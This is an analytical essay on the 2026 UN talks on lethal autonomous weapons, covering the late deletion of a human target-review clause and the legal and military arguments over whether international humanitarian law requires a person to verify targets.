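| Reference to ethics deleted | Final day, according to the *Post* | The United States and Russia, according to the *Post* and Human Rights Watch |
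| References to design and development deleted | By the final report | "Certain states", including the same two, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Human review clause deleted | Final day, according to the *Post* | The United States and Russia, according to the *Post* alone |

Several participants contributed to narrowing the legal framework, and this did not require closed meetings or a team of ten lawyers. An American delegate proposed the narrower wording in open session, and Türkiye asked for wording that was narrower still. In den Bosch put the American version into a draft, which Switzerland and Brazil then called a landing zone.

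The attribution is firmest for predictability, reliability and ethics, where the *Post*, which had seen documents, and Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, both name the United States and Russia. The two sources may not be fully independent, since Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke to the *Post*. Only the *Post* attributes the removal of the human review clause to the two governments. Its account is plausible for the United States, whose delegate had opposed the nearest thing to a compulsory human check in front of the other delegations on Tuesday. There is less on the record about Russia. On Thursday its delegate asked only for fine-tuning. A week later he said that states should decide for themselves on the "specific forms and methods" of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. That view is consistent with deleting one such method but does not prove that Russia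 asked for the deletion. The press accounts do not say which delegation proposed which cut.

Besides Türkiye, Israel had also opposed both the condition in paragraph 36 and most of the measure that contained the human assessment. Le Poidevin lists Russia, India and Türkiye as supporters of the US preference for guidelines over a binding treaty. Support for that preference does not show that India, for instance, wanted any particular sentence removed.

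The following week, Austria's delegate complained about "important paragraphs deleted" and about last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, from "a few delegations", which he did not name. "A few" usually means more than two, and In den Bosch himself had removed one of the paragraphs Austria missed, the one on manufacture and stockpiling. Still, a government that had worked for a stronger text confirmed in open session that a small group had reshaped the draft late. This supports the *Post*'s main claim, though not its details. The United States and Russia were very probably the main force behind the final deletions, but the American role is much better documented than the Russian one.

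The delegations that had warned against further dilution did not block the report. Switzerland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria could each have done so, and in a formal sense they share responsibility for what it left out, but they were agreeing to a package. Austria's delegate said that its level of ambition was "quite below our expectations" but that it provided a solid basis for a treaty negotiation. Human Rights Watch likewise called the text watered down but still a sufficient foundation. Türkiye's delegate had the opposite concern, and said that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as settled customary law. In den Bosch told the parties that each delegation had felt it "had to make challenging concessions".

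The adoption by consensus shows that none of the 128 governments thought a human check on targets was worth losing the whole report. It is therefore poor evidence that they thought the check unnecessary. Some had hoped to gain treaty negotiations in return for giving it up, but these did not follow in November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

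## The case for requiring the check, and the harms critics foresee

Panama, Bangladesh, Ireland and Austria, which all joined the consensus on 4 September, had wanted firm wording on the human role. So had the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots. Hardly any of them asked for a person to approve every target. They wanted rules specific enough that someone would have to judge an attack and be able to act on that judgement. Their arguments support rules of different strength, and only one argument supports a check on each target.

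### Catching a machine's mistake

The argument from error is the one that most newspaper readers would think of. One can assemble it from what the ICRC and several delegations said:

1. An autonomous weapon can mistake a civilian, or a fighter who is surrendering, for a lawful target.
2. A person who looks at the target before the strike can recognize some of these mistakes.
3. No later safeguard can prevent the harm.
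4. So a person should look at the target before every strike.

In its August working paper, the ICRC found it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violating the law. Its concern covered wounded, sick and surrendering combatants as well as civilians. A weapon set to attack anyone carrying a rifle might kill a man holding his rifle above his head to surrender.

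According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, Sri Lanka's delegate went further and said that recognizing surrender, like weighing proportionality, takes a kind of reasoning that machines "simply cannot perform". Better software could prove her wrong, so the ICRC's claim, which relies only on a risk in realistic combat, is easier to defend.

How often reviewers catch such mistakes is an empirical question. The third step of the argument is the weakest. Finland's delegate pointed out that a weapon's software can abort an attack after an operator no longer can, which would make the machine the last safeguard. But software that has mistaken a civilian for a fighter will probably repeat the mistake a second later, because it is still using the same sensors and stored target description. A rule that makes a radar-hunting munition break off when the radar goes silent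 won't make it break off because there is a clinic next door. An independent sensor could catch some of these errors, so this reply to Finland is stronger for today's simpler munitions than for all possible designs.

The ICRC proposed limiting what the weapons may attack, and did not itself conclude that a person should look at every target. One addition would have banned any system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The other would have restricted targets to objects that are military by nature. Nobody could then lawfully use a weapon designed to tell fighters from civilians, and the worst case in the argument would not arise. The ICRC also feared that police forces would use anti-personnel systems, and that armed groups would acquire or modify them. Reviewing military targets would do little to prevent either.

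The July draft contained neither addition. It allowed weapons that target people as long as their users could comply with the law, so more depended on a human check.

### Judging a particular attack

The legal argument begins with proportionality. Someone has to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on the place and time of the attack. Norway's delegate concluded that humans must still "apply the law to the facts at hand". Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, both observers, said in a joint statement that the assessment should not happen "generally and abstractly" and should consider the operational circumstances.

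According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC's representative told the meeting that the draft's first measure put human judgement into practice and the others put control into practice. The probable deletion of the first measure therefore matters more than its few words suggest. Without it, the text could still call for limits on a weapon's area and duration, but it would no longer expressly call for a person to work out what limits the law requires in a given attack. Pakistan's delegate described the same order, in which judgement determines what the law requires and control makes that judgement effective.

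Israel's delegate objected that the text should focus on the legal outcome and not regulate how decisions are made. But the result of an attack alone does not show whether it was lawful under the proportionality rule. An attack that kills nobody can still be unlawful if the commander expected heavy civilian losses for a trivial gain. Ukraine's delegate mentioned the standard that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed for such cases, under which a court considers what a reasonable military commander would have done. To apply it, the court needs a person whose expectations it can examine.

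This reply shows that somebody must judge, but not that they must do so after the weapon has found its target. A commander who thinks carefully before launch seems to meet that requirement.

Ireland tried to close that gap with an argument about time. Its delegate said that a determination made once, before activation, becomes "progressively less meaningful" the longer a weapon operates, according to the United Nations transcript for that morning. A commander's judgement about a valley at dawn is good evidence ten minutes later but poor evidence by evening, when displaced families may be on the road. Ireland therefore proposed that people stay able to act on their judgement throughout, and wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, one of the few provisions that would have stopped a weapon from operating indefinitely on an old decision.

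The US delegate said he appreciated the concern and offered measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", but only "to the extent feasible". Earlier that afternoon, Pakistan's delegate had distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. That distinction explains why the US offer might not satisfy Ireland. A commander who sends a weapon beyond radio range can take every care beforehand and still truthfully say that cancelling the attack was never feasible. Under Ireland's wording, the lack of any means to intervene would itself have been a problem.

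Ireland maintained that state practice already meets its standard. That is plausible for weapons that fly for a few minutes or stay in contact with a crew. The standard would have real drawbacks for long missions under jamming, though those are also the missions in which the original judgement becomes outdated.

### Answering for an unlawful strike

Panama's delegate argued that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation led to a war crime. Sri Lanka's delegate gave the criminal-law version, which runs roughly as follows:

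1. To convict someone of a war crime, a court needs proof of intent and knowledge, which lawyers call *mens rea*.
2. A court cannot convict a machine.
3. If a weapon selects a target that nobody foresaw, the people who launched it may have had neither intent nor knowledge regarding that target.
4. So an unlawful killing may leave nobody to convict.

An officer who had assessed the target would at least be someone whose knowledge a prosecutor could investigate.

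Both sides accept that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement from the March session, welcomed the draft's recognition of this. In den Bosch told Reuters that month, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some delegations therefore want new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps". The same fact can also support the case against new rules, because a state answers for what its forces do with any weapon, and a commander who launches one recklessly has made a personal decision that a court can judge.

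That answers much of the argument, but not the case of a careful commander whose weapon still kills people who should have been spared. The state may then owe reparations, but no individual is guilty. Accidents with ordinary weapons can end the same way, so this gap is arguably not new, though it would widen if autonomous weapons made such cases common.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) attributes new accountability problems to the technical design of military AI, the way companies license it, and their role in developing and deploying it. Belgium's delegate raised such a case in September. The draft let a weapon make significant changes to its mission parameters if "a human" authorized them, and he pointed out that this human could be an employee of the manufacturer. He asked for the words "a human operating the system" instead.

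His example also applies to the human review clause. Calling for an assessment "by a human" does not identify an accountable person unless the text also ties that person to the attack. The first measure partly did this by placing the assessment within a responsible chain of command.

IANS connects explainability and traceability with determining who was responsible when something goes wrong, and losing them probably hurt accountability as much as deleting the human check did. A prosecutor who knows that an officer assessed a target still has to find out what information the officer had received from the weapon.

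A required check can also misplace blame. If an operator has a few seconds to approve a target on a screen, the operator becomes the obvious person to punish for a mistake that began in the software. Among supporters of the check, Bangladesh's delegate did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria's warned against "nominal or ineffective" involvement and asked for enough control to make an informed judgement. Neither proposed how much time or information an operator should have.

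### Compliance on paper

Supporters of detailed wording had argued all week that a general affirmation of human control and judgement, like the one that remained in the draft, achieves little by itself because a government can satisfy it with paperwork.

The August condition requires people to determine that an attack would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate said that once somebody makes that determination in good faith, the state has met the paragraph's requirement, whether or not it had any way to constrain what the weapon then did. Switzerland's delegate said that a prior assessment is not sufficient and that the necessary technical and operational measures "must actually be implemented".

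Others objected to the verbs. Bangladesh's delegate said that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked "turning essential safeguards into options". Ireland's delegate argued that if the measures became illustrative, the text would lose its main added value and only restate IHL. He saw the convention's purpose as explaining how general rules work when the technology changes.

The ICRC thought the list was already close to the minimum. The list set no maximum area or duration for an attack, and two of its measures required only that users be able to limit or deactivate a weapon, not that they do so. Sweden and Belgium added that "human judgement and control" was itself a concession. They and many other governments had begun by asking for "meaningful human control", and they saw each compromise become the starting point for the next.

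Australia's delegate replied that the right measures depend on the circumstances and that his government could not support wording that required all of them every time. The ICRC held that all of them are necessary but that their details vary, which only partly resolves the disagreement. Norway, otherwise one of the stronger advocates of human control, was content with In den Bosch's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Italy's delegate opposed the limit on engagements because she thought it could lead to a proliferation of systems. Presumably, an army would buy more weapons and allow each one fewer engagements.

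The argument about paperwork also counts against the human review clause. If that clause was the one on human assessment of legal obligations, a lawyer's signature before the mission might have satisfied it. On its own, the clause was nearly as easy to satisfy on paper as the general phrase that survived. It did more as part of the list, which also required the same people to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration.

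### Legal compliance and the ethical objection

According to the ICRC, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. A commander could meet that standard by sending a radar-hunting munition over empty desert for twenty minutes with nobody watching. This is far from the real-time control that Sri Lanka's delegate wanted. Under the ICRC's view, a human check is one of several ways to comply with the law, and it may be unnecessary in the desert example.

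In its August 2026 paper, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, Stop Killer Robots warned that the talks had come to focus on legal compliance and risked playing down the broader importance of human control over force. It called anti-personnel systems a critical ethical issue as well as a legal one. Panama's delegate similarly spoke of a "dangerous moral red line".

The reason given for requiring a human check matters because the technology is improving. Suppose a future weapon distinguishes fighters from civilians more accurately than soldiers do. If reviewers overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, the argument from error would then count against the check. The argument about responsibility would be only partly weakened, since mistakes would be rarer but no easier to attribute. The objection to machines deciding whom to kill would be unaffected. That objection is also the hardest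 of the three to turn into wording that a military lawyer could apply, and the deleted reference to ethical considerations was about as close as the draft came.

The three organizations disagreed less about tactics. All three wanted a ban on anti-personnel systems but were prepared to start treaty negotiations from a text without one. Human Rights Watch said in its statement of 1 September that such changes "can wait for negotiations".

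### The predictions after 26 September

Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch gave the best-known warning in comments to the *Washington Post*. "It could mean machines can make life-and-death decisions without human control," she said, according to NV. She predicted "more civilian harm, less accountability and a faster slide into riskier, automated warfare".

"It" could refer to the loss of the human check or to the whole text. NV places the quotation directly after the sentence on the human review clause, so she seems to be describing the loss of that check. IANS and Yu both connect her warning with weaker rules in general. 谭 attributes the same predictions to an unnamed expert or experts, as what would follow if the rules for lethal AI weapons were too weak. The whole text is the safer reading because three of the four accounts support it.

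The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026), in *США и Россия ослабили правила для боевого ИИ*, reports that the draft no longer requires a human to check targets and adds that this may increase the risk of mistaken attacks and civilian casualties. The prediction appears in UNN's own summary of the article, which does not attribute it to a lawyer or an officer.

| Feared harm | Who raised it | What they tied it to |
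|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attacks and civilian casualties | UNN | The human review clause |
| More civilian harm, less accountability, faster automated warfare | Coyle | Probably the weakened text as a whole |
| Weapons that leave too little room for human judgement and accountability | Ireland, before the deletion | Putting "control" before "human judgement" without stronger wording elsewhere |
| Unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering fighters | ICRC, before the deletion | The lack of a ban on anti-personnel systems |

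According to 谭's summary, an analysis by the East Asia Institute in Seoul attributed the deletions to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russian distrust of Western-led rules. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told the *Post* that the two governments can block "any significant progress" towards a treaty.

The deletion could not directly cause any of the predicted harms, because removing a sentence from a non-binding report did not make any unlawful attack lawful. Harm would have to come later, through a weaker treaty or through governments that treat the report as a guide to acceptable practice. Stop Killer Robots' August paper cites reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but it presents them as cases of "military AI more broadly". These cases are evidence that AI-assisted targeting can harm civilians,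 but they provide little evidence about this clause, because the draft did not cover software that only proposes targets to officers.

Human Rights Watch's assessments of the text are hard to reconcile. On 1 September it urged governments to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and said that anything less "would undo the progress" of 12 years. Six days later, after the cuts, it called the result "a sufficient foundation" for negotiations. The change is understandable, because the organization hoped for a negotiating mandate in November and had no other text to offer. But it suggests that campaigners thought a treaty conference could restore much of what the cuts had removed.

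Coyle's prediction of a faster slide into automated warfare depends less on any future treaty. She told the *Post* that the United States prefers voluntary guidelines whenever it wants to preserve its military and technological lead, and that it had taken the same approach to cyber and space. A government can change voluntary rules by itself. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that the slide was already under way, because a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise human judgement.

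## The case against requiring the check

The governments that resisted stronger wording objected to making human control a legal standard and to prescribing when and how every army's people must decide. None of them argued that machines should fight without human direction. Türkiye's delegate said her government was "in full agreement" about the practical value of human control as a matter of policy.

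### Control as law and control as good practice

The United States made its main argument on the morning of 1 September, when delegates discussed paragraphs 35 to 38. Its delegate said that control and human judgement help states comply with IHL but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards", according to the United Nations transcript. He objected to deriving a standard of control from IHL and then a set of required measures from that standard. He wanted to start from the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and to describe control and judgement as ways of carrying them out.

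Whether human control is a legal standard affects what counts as a violation. Suppose an army launches a radar-hunting munition after carefully estimating the risks, and the munition hits only radars. If control is a legal standard, a critic could still accuse the army of breaking the law because nobody could intervene during the flight. Under the American approach, the army would be judged only on whether it followed the rules on attacks.

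The US delegate added that states have different obligations under IHL because they have joined different treaties. Türkiye, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the most detailed rules on attacks. Its delegate said on Friday that Türkiye reads each "must" in the report as a reference to duties a state already has, and that the passages on control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL", according to the United Nations transcript. She also said that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and that nothing in the report requires governments to share source code or training data.

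This caution is reasonable. Lawyers can later cite a report adopted by consensus as evidence of what governments believe the law to be, so a state that declined to join a treaty has some reason to worry about acquiring the treaty's obligations this way.

But even if the American account of existing law is correct, it is only an objection to presenting the check as something the law already requires. A recommendation, marked as one, makes no such claim. The December draft had said that states "should" take the listed measures, and a sentence saying that a person should assess the attack would have met the objection. Austria answered more bluntly in 2025 that states had added to the law before, for instance in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and that doing so "is their job", according to Reaching Critical Will. That is a good reply to the argument that states should not write a rule because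 none exists, but it is less effective against the narrower American point, since this Group had no mandate to write a treaty.

The US delegation was also less hostile to a check than readers of the press accounts of the final night might think. In its second statement on 1 September, it named three measures as "always necessary" under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. Its proposed wording called the first a chain of "human command and control". It also thought the draft too weak in one place, because the text asked only that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, whereas the law requires them to do so where necessary. What was feasible, including in the time available, would affect how thorough an assessment had to be but would not remove the need for one, according to the United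 Nations transcript for that afternoon.

If the Americans held to that position until Friday, a plain deletion of the assessment was more than they had asked for.

### Air defence and the time to decide

The clearest practical objection was the air-defence example that Singapore's delegate raised against Ireland's proposal.

An officer on a ship under missile attack may not have time to check each target. Suppose the ship's radar detects ten missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so an officer who must approve every interception has five seconds for each missile, before subtracting the time the interceptors need to reach them. If the missiles were three times as fast, the officer would have less than two seconds for each. The officer could examine the first two or three properly and let the others through, or approve all ten without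 looking. A rule that a person must approve each interception would therefore either prevent an effective defence or become a formality that crews learn to ignore.

Czechia's delegate used a similar case against the proposed limit on the number of engagements. A system facing several incoming threats may need to fire many times in a very short time, and the count alone is weak evidence of whether its use is lawful.

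Singapore's example is a sound objection to requiring people to approve each target, but the published drafts did not require that. Ireland had asked only for a capacity to intervene. Germany's delegate suggested solving the problem by deleting "throughout the operation of the system" from Ireland's sentence, and Finland's delegate agreed. People would still need to be able to give effect to their judgement. An air-defence crew could do this by choosing the sector of sky, setting the minimum speed of the objects to be engaged and switching the system off when the danger has passed, even if it could not stop a particular interceptor.

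The speed objection also hardly applies to many ground attacks. A munition that searches for military trucks for three hours is not defending anyone against an impact fifteen seconds away. Some ground targets are fleeting, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives off, but they usually leave minutes for a decision. People on foot move more slowly still. In these cases, the obstacle to human approval is more often the radio link. Türkiye's delegate argued that systems must keep enough autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves when an enemy disrupts their communications. This is a serious military reason, but it shows that a weapon may be unable to transmit a request for approval, not that a person would have had no time to answer it.

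The text could have exempted systems that intercept munitions in flight from any requirement for a person to act on each engagement. This would probably have met Singapore's concern, at least in the case its delegate described, but no delegation proposed it in Tuesday's debate. The supporters of new rules had little reason to refuse it. Gisel, speaking for the ICRC in August, stressed that the organization sought to prohibit only the two categories of autonomous weapons it considered the most dangerous, one of which was unpredictable systems, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ICRC also wanted to restrict targets to those that are military by nature, which would still have allowed attacks on incoming missiles.

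Drafters would have needed to define what an exception for missile defence covered. Crewed aircraft raise harder questions than missiles, and a government might describe an attack on a distant launch site as missile defence. Limiting the exception to munitions already in flight would have resolved most of these problems.

An exception for missiles would not have satisfied the United States or Israel, though, because it implies a rule for everything else, and both governments denied that existing law contains such a rule. The American qualifier "to the extent feasible" would have covered air defence without naming it, but Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity shows its drawback.

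### Judgement before launch

Israel's delegate objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because he thought joining the two words strongly suggested "ongoing human control over the operation of the system", though he conceded that other readings were possible. He said that in practice people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. He therefore wanted paragraph 37 to include measures taken before use in its list of factors. The US delegate similarly said that automated controls had been part of weapon systems for decades and had given effect to human judgements about what the law requires.

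Czechia's delegate explained the idea most fully, saying that human judgement can enter during legal review, testing and preparation for deployment. People can set a permitted target profile, limits on area and time, and conditions for starting and stopping the system. For the ship in the earlier example, engineers would test months ahead whether the system can tell a missile from an airliner. Before each watch, the commander would decide which sector to defend and rule out automatic fire there while civilian flights are crossing. The system would apply those decisions when the missiles appear.

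The appeal of setting limits in advance is that people make the decision when they have time to think. A commander who sets the limits in the morning can consult maps, intelligence and a lawyer, while an officer with five seconds to decide has only a symbol on a screen. Czechia also limited the argument, saying that a technical system may recognize or classify objects but may not make the legal assessment in place of a person, and that people must decide when a category of targets may be attacked.

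Singapore's delegate added that under IHL an attacker is judged on what could be expected and need not predict perfectly. In the debate on paragraph 25, he pointed out that a state can never determine the exact circumstances of an engagement, because the weather may change and the enemy may act unexpectedly. Both points are sound, but the second also weakens the case for relying on an early decision, which becomes less reliable the more circumstances can change after launch. Austria's delegate said that her government could not accept any wording that made a single prior authorization sufficient. Norway's delegate based the country's demand for reassessment on the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I.

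Ireland's point about ageing decisions applies here too. The argument for early judgement is strong for short operations against narrow classes of objects, such as ten minutes of missile defence over open sea. It gets weaker as operations cover a larger area, last longer and include more kinds of targets.

The case against requiring the check also depends on the limits being real. Israel nevertheless asked for the examples of such limits in paragraph 38 to be deleted or heavily qualified. Türkiye opposed limiting the number of engagements because that number is hard to set in advance when several platforms operate together. Germany wanted to drop the same limit because it thought a limit on the scale of an operation already covered the point, a reason that was easier to reconcile with early judgement.

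The removal of "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to reconcile with the argument. Doubts about their status in IHL are a reason not to present them as law, but anyone who defends relying on judgement before launch has good reason to keep them as recommendations.

### Leaving the method to each state

Russia's delegate said at the end of Tuesday's morning session that people must exercise control and judgement over these weapons, but that the specific methods are "at the discretion of the state concerned". He wanted paragraph 36 to say only that human beings exercise control, directly or indirectly, in accordance with applicable international humanitarian law. He wanted to delete the condition that they determine, from the anticipated effects, that an attack will be lawful.

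His reason was that someone might later misinterpret what a commander had expected, and that it was unclear who would decide whether the forecast had been correct. The problem is real, but it also arises with other weapons, because investigators have to establish what the commander expected in any disproportionate attack. The United States had suggested judging decisions by good faith and the information available at the time, and Canada proposed limiting the text to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Either proposal would have protected a careful commander from being judged in hindsight while keeping the forecast.

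Russia also asked to end the measure in paragraph 38(a) after the words "chain of command and control", without "going into the details contained in the second part of it". This would have cut the human assessment of legal obligations and the reference to ethical considerations. If 38(a) was the human review clause, Russia had asked for its deletion in open session three days before the final night. The request makes Russia's role better documented than its mild remarks on Thursday would suggest, though it does not prove what its diplomats did on Friday. Israel wanted the same cut. China's delegate asked for a smaller one, removing everything after "in particular", arguing that states understand their legal obligations differently and cannot have a uniform standard.

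The case for some discretion is sensible, because a navy protecting ships needs different procedures from an army using munitions near a town. A text that prescribed one procedure for both would probably suit neither. The US delegate made a milder version of this point when he said that states have different domestic arrangements for implementing IHL.

But letting states choose their own methods does not address the worry about weak national rules. A week after the adoption, Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the application of international law, according to the United Nations transcript. Under Russia's wording, a government could meet the control requirement by following whatever procedure it had written for itself. International humanitarian law would still bind that government, but other governments would have no agreed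 minimum standard for judging the procedure before something went wrong.

At the same meeting, the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, and India made a similar proposal. This would help conscientious governments learn from one another, but it would do less about a government with poor rules, which could stay silent or describe them flatteringly. The American list of three measures that are always necessary goes further toward solving this problem, because it sets a common minimum and leaves the details to each state. Russia's position included no such minimum beyond compliance with IHL itself.

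### The claim that autonomy reduces harm

Russia's delegate also told the meeting a week after the adoption that autonomous weapons have "big advantages" and can significantly reduce negative effects from the standpoint of IHL. He saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. The United States has made a related argument for years. In a 2020 statement to the same forum, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, it said that one of the principal challenges these technologies pose is using them for humanitarian and security benefits. It cited a guiding principle the Group had already agreed on, that the technology can help uphold compliance with IHL.

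The delegates said little in September about how autonomous weapons would protect civilians, but there are several possible ways. An interceptor may save people in a city. A munition can wait until a truck has left a crowded market, because it has no crew to put in danger. Software might also recognize a protected building that a tired operator would miss.

All of these are reasons not to ban the weapons. They count against a human check only if the check itself would destroy the benefit. It can do so in missile defence, where a delay can kill people on the defended side. It could also do so if reviewers often overruled the machine when it was right, but whether they would is an empirical question. In the truck example, a person could look before the strike without removing anything that makes the munition safer, although the attacker might lose some time and sometimes a target.

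The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm also holds only if they work as their designers expect in the conditions where an army uses them. This is another reason to keep the requirements for predictable and reliable operation.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom and Canada took positions between the two camps. The British delegate supported "control and human judgment" but told Portugal, which wanted control to be explicitly human, that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. She said that concentrating on one moment in a weapon's life risks overlooking others that matter. However, she called it critical to keep human judgement in applying the law, and tied that judgement to the effects people expect from an attack. To accommodate both points, she proposed referring to "measures of control" that give effect to "legally salient judgments",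 meaning the judgements that the law requires somebody to make. Japan supported the idea, and France found parts of it promising.

Canada preferred the original "human judgment and control". It would accept the reversed order only if the second part of paragraph 36 stayed, because that part described the human role in deciding how much control an attack needs. Russia wanted to cut that part, and the United States and Israel wanted to change it. But Canada sided with them on the list of measures, saying these were not cumulative obligations.

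The table sets out what each delegation said on 1 September about the passages closest to a human check.

| Delegation | Condition that people determine an attack will be lawful | Human assessment in 38(a) | Status of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed as a legal requirement | Replace with an assessment of effects | Three always necessary, others where feasible |
| Russia | Delete | Delete | Examples |
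| Israel | Replace with a requirement that use be lawful | Delete | Tools to use where appropriate |
| Türkiye | Could work with an assessment based on anticipated effects | No comment | Examples |
| Singapore | Broadly favourable, wanted to keep "anticipated" | No comment | No comment |
| United Kingdom | Link judgement to measures of control | Left for later | Left for later |
| Canada | Keep | Acceptable | Dependent on context |

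Türkiye's delegate was among the firmest opponents of any new legal standard. Even so, she could accept that people assess compliance from the anticipated effects of an attack, provided the text again said that this did not imply constant direct control. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada also accepted some assessment of those effects. It seems delegates could have agreed on Tuesday that somebody must make this assessment, with the method depending on the circumstances. The clearest obstacle was Russia's objection to treating forecasts as mandatory.

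Canada accepted Thursday's revised draft, and the British delegate found it clearer and more concise, according to the United Nations transcript. Neither government had asked for the further deletions that followed.

### Motives that others impute

Outside the meeting, commentators gave simpler explanations. *致命自主武器管控谈判破裂，美俄联手删除人类审查条款* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site Huxiu, says the United States did not want a review of each target to slow its military decisions. It also suggests that Russia, which uses drones and loitering munitions heavily in Ukraine, did not want international rules to restrict them. Coyle offers a similar explanation, that Washington prefers voluntary guidelines because it wants to protect its technological lead.

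These explanations are plausible, but neither delegation gave them. On 1 September, the United States mentioned time mainly as a limit on how much assessment is feasible, and Russia did not mention Ukraine. The commentary cites no documents or official statements showing what either government privately wanted.

The pattern of changes is slightly better evidence. A government concerned only with legal accuracy would probably propose rewording, as the US delegation did at length on Tuesday. Deleting a recommendation outright better fits a wish for freedom of action. But delegates had run out of time on the last evening, which could also explain the deletion, because removing a disputed sentence is quicker than agreeing on a better one.

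## Whether existing law already requires the check

If the law of war already requires a person to verify what an autonomous weapon is about to strike, the text deleted in September only restated that duty, and armies' obligations haven't changed. If the law leaves the question open, the deletion removed a safeguard. Lawyers disagree about whether a person must do the verifying and when, though few doubt that attackers must verify their targets.

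### Article 57 and the states it binds

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or ..." to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives and not civilians, civilian objects or things under special protection, such as hospitals. They must also verify, as far as feasible, that the protocol does not forbid the attack for some other reason.

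At the conference that negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry such a duty. Most states now interpret the duty more broadly. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the British military manual, which applies it to anyone with discretion over how to conduct the attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

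The negotiators also rejected a stricter version, which would have required planners to "ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives as military. The British delegate thought this absolute obligation unrealistic, and the conference settled on "feasible". Whether an army has broken this particular rule therefore depends on whether it took every feasible step, regardless of what it hit.

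The United States is not a party to the protocol, but a customary version of the rule binds states that never joined. The ICRC's study of customary law lists it as Rule 16. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars. Even Jensen (2020), who firmly opposes any human-judgement requirement, writes in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57(2) "codifies the current customary law" and that states recognize its provisions as binding on all of them.

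American officials accept the substance of the duty. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the Defense Department, said in 2019 that law-of-war treaties are meant to ensure compliance with distinction, proportionality and "the obligation to take feasible precautions". Jensen reports that Ney saw human control only as a means to that end. The 2023 revision of the department's Law of War Manual is more specific. According to Sari, it tells attackers to review the accuracy and reliability of their information and confirm that the person or object they are about to attack is the intended target. The manual is guidance for American forces, so it is better evidence of what the Pentagon thinks its own troops must do than of what it thinks customary law requires of everyone.

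In Geneva, the US delegate denied that existing law requires a specific legal determination. That position is easiest to reconcile with the guidance if a machine can confirm the target on a commander's behalf.

### The four parts of verification

Sari finds four activities in the single verb that Article 57 uses. Suppose an army is hunting a mobile rocket launcher. Its analysts gather information such as drone images and radio intercepts. They then assess how reliable it is, asking how old the images are and whether the enemy uses decoys. The third activity is legal characterization, which means concluding that a launcher of this kind is a military objective the army may attack. Finally, someone has to single out the target by confirming that the vehicle in the sights is the launcher and not a lorry that has since parked in the same spot. Sari calls this last activity individuation.

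Only the legal characterization is explicit in the article. Sari infers the first two parts from the ordinary meaning of "verify", which is to test a claim against evidence. He infers the fourth from the object of the verb, "the objectives to be attacked", which are particular things. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives is therefore not enough to establish that a particular vehicle is one.

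Court decisions support him on this point. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeals judges refused to assess attacks by the general character of the zones where they took place. Both cases are good authority that verification concerns a particular object, but they don't establish who or what must do the verifying, because the attackers were people using ordinary weapons.

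The duty also continues after a target is put on an approved list, as the Danish and Norwegian manuals state. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. Under NATO's procedure, headquarters staff validate a target from a folder of intelligence, sometimes weeks ahead, but the crew must still make a "positive identification" immediately before engaging. For a planned attack, Sari considers the duty complete at that moment, because nobody has connected the target in the folder with the thing in front of the weapon until then.

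An autonomous weapon disrupts this sequence. When a crew launches a radar-hunting munition without knowing where any radar is, they can complete the legal characterization but have no particular radar to single out yet. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty when the weapon is activated. Part of it remains unfulfilled until the weapon finds a radar, and by then the weapon is making the identification.

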